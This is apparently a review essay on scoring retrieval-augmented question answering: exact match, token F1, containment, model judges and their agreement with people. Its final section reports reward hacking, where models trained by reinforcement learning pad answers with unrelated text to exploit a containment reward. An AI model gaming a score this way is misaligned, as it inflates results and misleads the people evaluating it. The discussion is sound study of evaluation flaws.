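Adding different documents raised judged correctness by 11 to 24 points. Exact match and token F1 drifted downward over the same answers, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that the extra documents made the answers worse. Ross and colleagues attribute the decline to answer length. Although the prompt asked for the shortest correct answer, answers grew longer as the number of documents increased, and the models whose answers grew most lost the most on exact match. Token recall, which ignores extra words, rose along with the judge's scores.

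The copies serve as a control because they added no information. Judged correctness stayed almost level, yet exact match still fell. The copies are also evidence against the possibility that the gains came from the judge's leniency toward longer answers. The judge was instructed to accept any answer that included the reference answer along with other material, so longer answers had more chances to pass. If this leniency had produced the gains, five copies should have produced some of them too.

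The experiment measures the effect of adding documents to a prompt that already has one. It provides little evidence about the effect of adding documents to a prompt that has none, because the models answered at most 4% of the questions correctly without documents. When closed-book accuracy is that low, even a very unfair score will show a gain.

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) compares several retrieval methods on 1,000 real questions from HotpotQA, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers in all the systems below. Standard RAG searches once. Iter-Retgen uses its previous answer as the next search query, IRCoT alternates between searching and writing out a step of reasoning, and Adaptive-RAG picks a strategy based on the question's estimated difficulty. FAIR-RAG, the paper's own method, lists what information is still missing after each search and then searches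 for it.

| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Containment (%) | Model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 23.8 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 59.8 |
| Iter-Retgen | 26.5 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 62.1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 14.4 | 23.9 | 36.8 | 62.8 |
| IRCoT | 0.6 | 8.7 | 39.9 | 63.1 |
| FAIR-RAG, up to three rounds | 33.2 | 44.7 | 40.4 | 69.7 |

IRCoT scores 23.2 points lower than a single search on exact match, but 7.1 points higher on containment and 3.3 higher with the judge. Its exact match score is presumably lower because its replies contain reasoning. Adaptive-RAG shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. FAIR-RAG leads on all four scores, so the paper's main claim doesn't depend on which score is used.

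The judge here was also Llama 3 8B. One person checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 90% of them. The judge may still have accepted too many wrong answers, since it accepted 50.3% of the answers from another system, ReAct, although only 9.6% of them contained a reference answer. The small differences in the last column are therefore uncertain, but IRCoT's near-zero exact match clearly results from how its answers were worded.

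String scores compare systems much more accurately when the systems answer in the same style. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares five methods that all use Qwen 2.5 7B and the same retriever, with scores averaged over seven benchmarks. Exact match, token F1 and a model judge rank the five identically. The best method leads plain RAG by 4.1 points on exact match and 4.8 with the judge. If we treat the judge's verdicts as correct, between 78% and 80% of each method's correct answers also counted as exact matches. Because this share is almost constant, exact match slightly shrinks the differences between methods but doesn't change their order.

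Every system in the last two comparisons retrieves, so neither shows what happens to s when a model goes from no documents to some.

### The gain as a log ratio

Dado and colleagues compare answers with and without documents, and they object to measuring the difference by exact match and token F1. They argue that these scores do not fully account for redundant or false content, or for whether an answer meets the asker's information need. They conclude that the scores are limited in measuring answer quality and, "by extension, the true gain achieved by RAG". They support this by citing the paper that introduced Ragas rather than an experiment of their own.

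Their aim is to predict, for each question, whether documents will help. They define the gain on a question as

gain = log [(Q with documents + ε) / (Q without documents + ε)],

where Q is the quality of the answer compared with the reference answer, and ε is 10⁻¹², which keeps the ratio defined when Q is 0. Huly and colleagues had introduced the measure for text completion. It is positive when the documents improve the answer.

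With a score of 0 or 1, the formula gives only three values. The gain is 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong, the natural logarithm of 10¹² (about 27.6) if only the answer with documents is right, and −27.6 if only the closed-book answer is right. The average over a benchmark is therefore 27.6 times the difference between the two average scores, so the formula adds no information beyond exact match or containment.

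With a continuous score, the natural log ratio measures proportional change, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1 (about 2.3 in both cases). The first rise could come from replacing one wrong answer with another that happens to resemble the reference slightly more.

Dado and colleagues use three continuous scores, all from models much smaller than a typical judge:

- **Embedding similarity.** The model E5 turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
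- **Cross-encoder similarity.** A model based on RoBERTa reads both answers together and rates how closely related they are, from 0 to 1.
- **Entailment.** A DeBERTa model estimates the probability that the reference answer entails the candidate answer.

They tested two models, Falcon3 10B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,600 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The retriever, either BM25 or E5, searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages, and the top five passages went into the prompt. For Falcon3 with BM25, they also had GPT-4o judge the answers. These are the differences between the average scores with and without documents, in points on a 0–100 scale.

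| Score | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Cross-encoder similarity | 6.3 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Entailment | 7.8 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 9.7 | 20.8 | 14.1 |

All four scores rise with retrieval on every benchmark, most on HotpotQA and least on Natural Questions. The gains in embedding similarity are small partly because this score usually stays between 0.7 and 1, with even unrelated answers scoring fairly high.

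### Where the three scores disagree

For Llama 3.1 with BM25, even whether documents appear to help depends on which of the same three scores is used. Each cell gives the average without documents, then with them.

| Benchmark | Embedding similarity | Cross-encoder similarity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.795 → 0.803 | 0.306 → 0.345 | 0.439 → 0.329 |
| HotpotQA | 0.776 → 0.816 | 0.251 → 0.360 | 0.277 → 0.305 |
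| TriviaQA | 0.880 → 0.911 | 0.566 → 0.670 | 0.680 → 0.636 |

On Natural Questions, retrieval modestly raised both similarity scores but substantially lowered the entailment score. TriviaQA showed a milder version of the same conflict. With the E5 retriever, all three scores rose on all three benchmarks.

One possible explanation is that BM25's passages did mislead Llama 3.1. A wrong answer of the right type, such as another city, can be quite similar to the reference answer, so the similarity scores could fail to reflect the harm.

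The other possibility is that the wording of Llama's answers changed. The entailment score requires the reference to entail the candidate, so it penalises added details even when they are true, and documents supply such details. If so, the entailment score has the same weakness as exact match, and Llama's answers became longer without getting worse. Dado and colleagues report neither the lengths of the answers nor their exact match scores, so their figures don't show which explanation is correct.

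Dado and colleagues also report evidence for string scores. For Falcon3 with BM25, they calculated the gain on each question under five scores: the three above, GPT-4o as a judge, and containment match. The gains correlated strongly, and they conclude that the methods identify largely the same questions as benefiting from retrieval. The entailment scores themselves, before gains are calculated, also correlate closely with both containment and the judge. If the score that needs the least computation picks out largely the same questions as GPT-4o, the case against it is weaker than their introduction suggests.

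This agreement covers only containment, the string score that longer answers affect least. The comparison leaves out token F1 and strict exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to the reference, so the paper asserts their flaws more than it tests them. The comparison also covers only Falcon3 with BM25, while the conflict over the direction of the gain occurs with Llama 3.1.

Correlation also can't detect a shift that affects every question equally. Suppose one score gives gains of 3, 2 and 1 on three questions, and another gives 1, 0 and −1. The correlation is perfect, but the average gain is 2 under the first score and 0 under the second. If documents made every answer a little longer, a string score could fall by about the same amount on every question and still correlate well with a judge. Strong correlations therefore support using containment to find the questions that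 benefit from retrieval, but they don't show that it measures the average benefit correctly.

### Retrieving only when it helps

The choice of score also affects a system's behavior if its builders use the measured gain to decide when to retrieve. Dado and colleagues found that the average gain was positive, but many questions had no gain, and over 30% of the HotpotQA questions had a negative one. Some of these losses are probably trivial, since with a continuous score any slightly less similar wording counts as a loss. Still, the result suggests using the retrieved documents only if the predicted gain is above 0.

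Statistics of the question alone barely predicted the gain from retrieval, with correlations of about 0 to 0.1 between predicted and actual gain. The best predictor uses the question, the passages and both finished answers, and reached correlations of up to 0.89 on TriviaQA, but it requires the model to write two answers to every question. Another predictor, the Internal Prober, uses the model's internal state before the model writes anything, which reduces the computation for generating text by 82% to 95%. Its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61.

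Retrieving only for selected questions usually beat retrieving for every question, but how much it helped depends on the score and the baseline. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with BM25 on Natural Questions.

| Strategy | Embedding similarity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Never use documents | 0.795 | 0.439 |
| Always use documents | 0.803 | 0.329 |
| Internal Prober decides | 0.819 | 0.455 |
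| Predictor with both answers decides | 0.824 | 0.451 |
| Best possible choice each time | 0.830 | 0.538 |

When answers are scored by entailment, the Internal Prober closes 60% of the gap between always using documents and the best possible choice, but simply never using documents closes 53%. Never using documents is the worst strategy in the table when answers are scored by embedding similarity.

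Most of these results use the same score to train a predictor and to evaluate it, so a predictor could learn the score's quirks. Dado and colleagues checked this by re-scoring the choices for Falcon3 with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, the predictor that reads both answers had closed half of the gap when it was trained and evaluated on embedding similarity. Under GPT-4o, its choices scored 0.513, slightly below the 0.525 for always using documents, although the difference was not significant. The Internal Prober's choices scored about 0.50 on Natural Questions under GPT-4o, compared with 0.477 for always using documents. Dado and colleagues suggest that it is more robust because it learned to predict all three scores together.

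### Rare and famous subjects

An earlier form of selective retrieval depended only on how famous the question's subject was. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that retrieval helps most on PopQA questions about obscure subjects and can hurt on questions about famous ones. The study therefore set a popularity threshold for each type of question and retrieved only for subjects below it. The best combination, with GPT-3, reached 46.5%, which was 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Small models gained much less because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that they almost always had to use it.

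PopQA scores by containment, so it penalizes longer answers very little. But a change of wording could still produce part of the finding that retrieval helps on rare subjects and hurts on famous ones, because its effect on the score is proportional to accuracy. Suppose documents lower the capture rate (the share of correct answers that the metric accepts) from 95% to 90% on all questions. If a model answers 80% of questions about famous subjects correctly with or without documents, its score falls from 76% to 72%, and retrieval appears to hurt. On rare subjects, where accuracy might rise from 15% to 45%, the same fall in the capture rate would barely reduce the measured gain. This effect is too small to explain the benefit on rare subjects, but the harm on famous ones is less secure because it is smaller.

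Later work supports the first half of the finding, though again with string scores. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits PopQA by how common each question's subject is and scores answers by exact match. It reports that models do poorly from memory on rare subjects and that retrieval reduces the problem. It also shows that much depends on the retriever. Contriever's top ten passages contained a reference answer for 80.0% of questions about common subjects but only 52.3% of those about rare ones, while the paper's own retriever reached 74.5% on the rare ones. This is also a string test, and a passage can contain the right name without answering the question.

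Li and colleagues did not split the questions by popularity, but their PopQA results fit the idea that models with more knowledge gain less.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | With ten documents (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.4 | 53.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.1 | 52.1 | 26.0 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 37.2 | 51.9 | 14.6 |

The three models score almost the same with documents, so their gains differ almost entirely because their closed-book scores differ. Errors in the closed-book scores distort the gains. If string matching missed more of one model's closed-book answers than another's, the first model would appear to benefit more from retrieval.

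Neither study re-scored the comparison between rare and famous subjects with a judge. Dado and colleagues indirectly support the claim that retrieval hurts on famous subjects, since retrieval lowered the score on some questions under all three of their measures. But they did not use PopQA or sort questions by fame, so the claim that the harm is specific to famous subjects still rests mainly on string scores.

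### When exact match decides what a model knew

Exact match can distort a study further if it also determines which questions count as known. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. A question was "known" to a model if its closed-book answer had an exact match of 1, and "unknown" otherwise. For Qwen2.5 7B, 18.5% of the questions were known. Adding passages from a trained retriever lowered exact match on these by 51.2 points and raised it on the unknown ones by 8.0. The overall change was

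0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points.

Pandey concludes that retrieval destroys much of what small models know and, with ordinary retrievers, does them more harm than good.

The definition exaggerates the first effect. A question counts as known only if exact match accepted the model's wording, so the capture rate for known questions starts at 100%, and any later change of wording can only lower it. If a model kept all its knowledge but exact match accepted only 60% of its new wordings, it would appear to lose 40 points. The unknown group also includes questions that the model had answered correctly in other words.

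The overall change does not depend on this split, but it is small enough for the wording of answers to matter. When the 7B model was given a passage containing the answer, its score on unknown questions rose from 14.6% to about 21% after Pandey relaxed the scoring to accept partial matches and wordy answers. That increase exceeds the overall loss of 3 points, so whether the loss would remain under the relaxed scoring depends on how much the closed-book score would also rise.

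Wording does not explain most of the failures, though. Even when a passage contained the answer, 61% of the 7B model's failures were classed as irrelevant text and 24% as refusals. Retrieval was also unusually poor because Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. The top five passages contained an answer for only 10.5% of questions with BM25 and 16.3% with the trained retriever, so a real loss in accuracy is plausible. In this setup, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 24.0% to 16.5% on Natural Questions with BM25. Dado and colleagues used the same model and retriever but searched all of Wikipedia, and they found a gain under two of their three scores.

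### What to hold fixed

To isolate the effect of documents, a researcher should test the same model with and without them, using the same questions and the same instructions about answer length and form. The answer key and the documents should also date from about the same time, since a model that uses newer documents loses points against an outdated key.

Identical instructions are not enough, because answers in the study by Ross and colleagues grew longer even under a prompt that asked for the shortest one. So someone has to grade a sample of answers from each condition, without knowing which answers came with documents. The sample gives s and f separately for the two conditions, and rearranging the formula for the average score gives an estimate of true accuracy:

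a = (score − f) / (s − f).

In the opening example, dividing by the capture rate turns exact match scores of 18% and 45.5% back into accuracies of 60% and 65%. This correction needs a large sample. With 100 correct answers graded in the second condition, the capture rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the estimated accuracy could be anywhere from 58% to 75%. That is precise enough to show that most of the 27.5-point gain in exact match came from wording, but not to confirm a five-point gain in accuracy.

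Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, replaced exact match with a model judge after checking that the judge agreed with people on 98 of 100 answers. For smaller gains, it is better to have people grade the answers. They can skip every question on which the model gave the same answer with and without documents, since those questions can't contribute to the gain.

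A control run can show how much of a change in score comes from wording alone. One kind keeps the retrieved text fixed and varies how the system writes. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) compared two systems with nearly the same retrieval and attributed the difference in their scores on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, mainly to the wording of their answers. Another kind adds copies of a document, which contain no new information, as Ross and colleagues did. If four extra copies lower exact match by three points, then a three-point change after adding new documents is not evidence that the model answers more or fewer questions correctly.

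## Whether model judges are reliable enough to replace string matching

A model judge improves on exact match only if its own errors are fewer or less harmful than the ones it removes, where exact match rejects a correct answer because of its wording. Researchers test this by comparing the judge's grades with people's grades of the same answers. Judges are far more accurate than exact match in most of these tests, but their accuracy depends on the model, the type of answer and the quality of the reference answers.

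### Three judges on four datasets

Ho and colleagues tested three model judges on 1,288 hand-labelled answers, eight for each of 161 questions from HotpotQA and three other datasets. Qwen 2.5 72B agreed best with the hand labels, with an average correlation of 0.85, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 0.75 and Mistral 7B at 0.65. Even Mistral 7B did better than token F1, whose correlation rose only from 0.40 to 0.45 with the best cut-off they tried.

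Qwen's agreement with people varied by type of answer.

| Type of answer | Answers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |

Answers about jobs were hard to judge because people often have several. For a question about which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, the reference answer is "actor", but Qwen accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human annotator rejected. Qwen also accepted "hip hop artist" for a person whose reference answer also lists wrestling and acting. The figures for jobs and dates are rough because they come from only nine and two questions, respectively.

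Qwen's correlation varied little across five versions of the prompt, from 0.85 to 0.91, and was highest when the judge was not given the passage. Mistral's varied more, from 0.65 to 0.80.

Ho and colleagues also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer when six other judges all rejected it. Among answers that exact match had rejected, this happened for 5.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and less than 1% of those from each of three other models. They concluded that there was no self-preference bias. However, Llama 3.1 8B may have accepted other models' wrong answers just as readily, so the count doesn't separate favouritism from general leniency.

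Judging was probably easier here than in open-domain question answering, because the models answered from supplied passages and so could use the same names as the reference answers. Two of the paper's authors did the labelling, with one person per question. They dropped 39 of the 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong, so the correlation of 0.85 applies only to questions with correct reference answers.

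### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

Many papers report only the percentage of answers on which the judge and a person agree. If 90% of the answers are correct, a program that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept their overall rate of accepting answers but gave the verdicts at random. If a person and the judge each accept 90% of the answers, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The next table shows three imaginary judges, each grading 100 answers.

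| Correct answers | What the judge accepts | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Everything | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90 | 85 correct and 5 wrong answers | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 45 correct and 5 wrong answers | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

The second judge accepts half of the wrong answers, but its raw agreement is as high as the third judge's. As the systems under test improve, they give fewer wrong answers, so raw agreement becomes a weaker measure of how well a judge rejects them.

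Recent checks of judges against people differ greatly in size, and the smaller ones omit kappa.

| Study | Judge | Items checked | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS-120B | 3,313 | 92.8 | 0.79 |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | GPT-4o | 235 | 90.2 and 86.0 | 0.81 and 0.73 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 98 | Not given |
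| *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 97 | Not given |

The *ListQA* check is the most informative of these. Its agreement and kappa imply that chance agreement was about 65%, which is high because most of the list items were wrong. A simple word-overlap rule reached 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.74 on the same items, so the judge was only modestly better. A small advantage is plausible here because list items are mostly short names, dates and titles.

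*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared its judge with two people separately, which is why there are two figures. The two people agreed with each other on 95.7% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.92, clearly more than the judge agreed with either of them. The smallest samples leave much room for error. Sun and colleagues found 98 agreements out of 100, so the true rate could be as low as 93%. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found 29 out of 30, so the true rate could be as low as 83%.

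*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a much larger gap between agreement and kappa when judges chose the better of two answers without a reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. Those figures imply chance agreement of 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the verdicts as balanced among three options.

Judges with high agreement can also make large errors in a system's total score. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models grade nine systems' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a system a score more than 10 points away from the human one. The three best judges were off by up to five points. Their score on Scott's π, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was about 0.88, compared with 0.96 for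 people.

Containment match scored only 0.64 on the same scale, but it ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, as high as GPT-4 Turbo's. A researcher who only wanted to know which model was better at TriviaQA could have used containment match instead of paying for a judge.

Thakur and colleagues also sorted one model's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers.

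### Judges and long answers

Model judges have been especially unreliable on long answers. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, zero-shot InstructGPT gave 47 wrong, unsupported answers. GPT-4 accepted 9 of them, BEM accepted 18, and InstructGPT itself, used as a judge, accepted 30. On the 301-question test, these mistakes alone raise InstructGPT's score by about 3, 6 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

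One question was who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson and added convincing details, but the annotators marked the answer wrong because he received the award in 1976. The case isn't clear-cut, since the award was for a film released in 1975.

InstructGPT, the judge that accepted most of these zero-shot answers, had also written them, but their length and detail are a more likely reason for its verdicts than self-preference. It scored its own short, few-shot answers eight points lower than human judges did.

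*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, from the same year, found the opposite error in its judge, GPT-3.5, which too often rejected correct long answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 93.6% of the short answers from a trained system but only 69.5% of the answers from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. String matching agreed with people on the Bing Chat answers more often than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 ranked Bing Chat last of five systems, while people ranked it first in one of the paper's two sets of human scores and second in the other.

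Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement on Bing Chat to 80.4%, but lowered it on the trained system to 90.2%. The judge also made some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, it accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

Later models were better judges. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, reused the 12 systems and 301 questions from the earlier study. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's scores differed from human scores by 2.4 points on average. Its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.91 with the human ranking, compared with 0.23 for exact match.

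GPT-3.5 Turbo also reached 0.91, although it scored every system five to nine points too low, with an average of about seven. Because the errors were similar across systems, their order hardly changed. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank systems even if it misjudges their accuracy.

Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin did not report how many of the 47 unsupported answers the newer judges accepted. GPT-4 Turbo scored zero-shot InstructGPT four points lower than people did, so it no longer overrated that system. But it may still have accepted false answers, and these would have offset some of the correct answers it rejected.

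Research on preferences suggests that the effect of length depends on the judge. In another paper called *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges compared answers with padded versions of the same answers. Three of them, including a Llama model, preferred the padded version, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A reference answer may limit the effect of padding, and these judges had none, so the result is a reason to test one's own judge rather than a measure of its bias.

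### Confident tone and wrong references

Model judges can also favour answers that express no uncertainty, according to earlier research that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Judging Against the Reference*, some of it their own. A judge with this bias would be more likely to accept "Ottawa" than "Probably Ottawa", although SimpleQA's rules treat both as correct.

Their own experiment tested whether judges follow the reference answer when it conflicts with what the judge model learned in training. They replaced reference answers with false ones of the same type, for example swapping one person's name for another's. For each question, they wrote one full-sentence answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. A judge should accept whichever answer matches the reference it receives. The table shows how often each judge gave the correct verdict for its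 reference when the false reference was another answer picked at random.

| Judge | Natural Questions, original reference (%) | Natural Questions, false reference (%) | PopQA, original reference (%) | PopQA, false reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 99.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
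| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

GPT-4o fell by 37 points on Natural Questions and 27 on PopQA. In most of its errors, it rejected an answer that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the substitute agreed with the judge's own knowledge, so the cause was a conflict with that knowledge and not difficulty with the instructions. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop on Natural Questions to 23 points.

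Random substitutes can be absurd. For example, the substitute answer to a question about the best goalkeeper named someone who was not a footballer. With more plausible substitutes, which better resemble real errors in a benchmark, Llama's drop on Natural Questions shrank from 33 points to 3.5, and GPT-4o's shrank to 13. GPT-5 dropped by only about one point. This is the clearest evidence that newer judges have improved, at least at following a reference.

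Whether a judge should follow a wrong reference is debatable. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin told the judges to use their own knowledge as well as the reference. One question asks who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived, and the reference answer is "Uninhabited". The judge correctly accepted the answer "Virginia Algonquians" in two of three verdicts.

A judge's freedom to depart from the reference can also do harm when the reference is right and the judge's training data is out of date. If a benchmark's makers update an answer after the judge was trained, the judge may mark the new answer wrong, so the score depends partly on what was in that data. A judge that follows the reference strictly avoids this problem but repeats every error in the answer key, as exact match does.

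*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* found one error among its 30 verdicts, and it was of this kind. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer was about an actor in the 2003 film. The judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer about the characters in the book, which is a more natural reading of the question.

### Changing the judge

Changing the judge can change which system scores higher. Ho and colleagues had three judges score the same answers to questions from Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset. The columns give the percentage of answers each judge accepted.

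| Model that answered | Mistral 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.6 | 80.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76.0 | 64.2 | 61.1 |

Mistral 7B leads by 16 points when Llama is the judge but trails by 10 when Mistral is. Human labels are needed to tell which judge's scores to trust. On Mistral 7B's answers, the Qwen judge's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human labels, compared with 0.63 for each of the other judges.

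Stronger judges give more similar scores. *ListQA* re-scored Claude Opus 4.6's answers with three smaller Qwen 3.5 models, and the total ranged from 34.5 to 36.2 points. Even the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, came within a point of the default judge. But Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 33.9, 34.6 and 35.0 with the default judge, so changing the judge for one of them could change their ranking.

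A comparison must use the same version of the judge throughout. This is no longer possible with the InstructGPT model that Kamalloo and colleagues used, because OpenAI withdrew it in January 2024. Open-weight judges with saved settings avoid this problem, and some are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

Small judges may need help, however. Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin gave the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr worked examples with explanations and took a majority vote over three responses, which raised its τ with people from 0.64 to 0.81. Using nine votes raised τ by only another 0.01, and each extra vote takes more compute. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that a vote among several different judges usually agreed with people better than a single judge did.

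### Judging only the mismatches

Ho and colleagues recommend the mixed procedure, in which the judge sees only the answers that exact match rejects. The result is

score = exact match + (1 − exact match) × the share of mismatches that the judge accepts.

A judge can grade only the answers that fail exact match. If 50% of a system's answers match exactly and the judge accepts 40% of the others, the score is 70%. Ho and colleagues found that this method gave almost the same scores as having the judge grade every answer.

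If a model judge grades only the answers that fail exact match, the saving depends on how a system words its answers. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the trained system EMDR² matched exactly on 53% of the questions, so a judge would have to grade only 47% of its answers, compared with 87% for zero-shot InstructGPT. Li, Mondal and colleagues paid $120 per 10,000 answers for GPT-4. At that price, judging every answer to the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions would cost about $43, while judging only those that fail exact match would cost about $20 for EMDR² and $38 for InstructGPT.

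The procedure counts every exact match as correct, which is nearly always right when the reference answers are sound. In the human evaluation by Adlakha and colleagues, only one of roughly 210 exact matches was wrong. Skipping the judge for exact matches can also prevent errors. When Thakur and colleagues gave their judges answers copied word for word from the answer key, several judges rejected some of them. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT rejected two exact matches, both on questions with a list of reference answers. It would have accepted them if the matching answer had been first in the list.

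The assumption that exact matches are correct fails when the reference is wrong or outdated, because a system that repeats the error gets full credit and its answer never goes to a judge. The 39 faulty references among Ho and colleagues' 200 questions suggest that this can happen often on some datasets. Sending every answer to a judge would catch some of these cases, but only if the judge can reject an answer that matches the reference. A more dependable check is to have people grade a sample of the exact matches and a sample of the judge's verdicts.

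Running containment match first would save more judge calls on long answers, but if the correct answer is Ottawa, it would accept "Toronto, not Ottawa" before the judge could reject it. Exact match may be enough without a judge when the answers are precise database values, as in ReCoQA.

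## What happens when systems are trained to raise these scores

Since 2025, researchers have also used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as training in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. In question answering, a model typically attempts each question several times, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Most of these systems are search agents, which are language models that decide when to search and what to search for.

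Training is more likely than evaluation to expose flaws in a score. A flaw affects an evaluation only if some system happens to write answers that benefit from it. During training, the model tries many kinds of answer and learns to write more of any kind that the score overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that more capable models are better at finding such flaws. However, training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the score. When answers get worse, the score is at fault if the reward rises, but the training method is more likely at fault if the reward falls too.

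### Exact match as the only reward

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to alternate between reasoning and searching. The only reward was for the exact match of the final answer, so a sensible search received no reward by itself. They avoided a trained reward model because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining the reward model adds computation and complexity. The second reason hardly applies to a model judge that only needs a prompt. Across seven benchmarks, including the four central ones, the trained models achieved average relative improvements of 41% (7B) and 20% (3B) over retrieval baselines.

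When a model is trained on the same score used to test it, some of the gain can come from how it words its answers. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this, although it used token F1 as the reward and exact match as the test. Training Qwen2.5 7B without any search raised its average exact match from 15.2% to 25.7%, and its score on PopQA, which was not in the training data, from 1.2% to 24.2%. Better reasoning may explain part of the rise, but prompting the untrained model to reason step by step reached only 3.8% on PopQA, so much of the improvement was presumably in the form of the answers.

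This affects the measured gain from retrieval. The Search-R1 version of the same model scored 38.2%, which is 23.0 points above the untrained closed-book model but only 12.5 above the one trained without search. The 12.5-point gain is the better estimate of what searching adds, because both trained models had learned to write short answers.

### Rewards that pay for long answers

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for a 7B Qwen2.5 model, testing it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle, whose questions all require several facts. The table gives containment scores in percent.

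| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Containment | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

Song and colleagues suggest that exact match was too strict a reward. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 29% of the answers from the model trained on it contained the reference answer, so the problem was not simply unusual wording. On HotpotQA, that model did nearly as well as the others. The rewards also differed in scale as well as matching rule, since exact match and containment gave 1 or −1 while F1 gave a value between 0 and 1.

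Under the containment reward, the model often surrounded the correct answer with unrelated text. Containment does not penalize extra words, which is a flaw in the score. Song and colleagues tried to limit this behaviour with format rules that allowed only a short final answer. Even so, on HotpotQA the containment-trained model's exact match was 11.6 points below its containment score, compared with 7.4 points for the F1-trained model.

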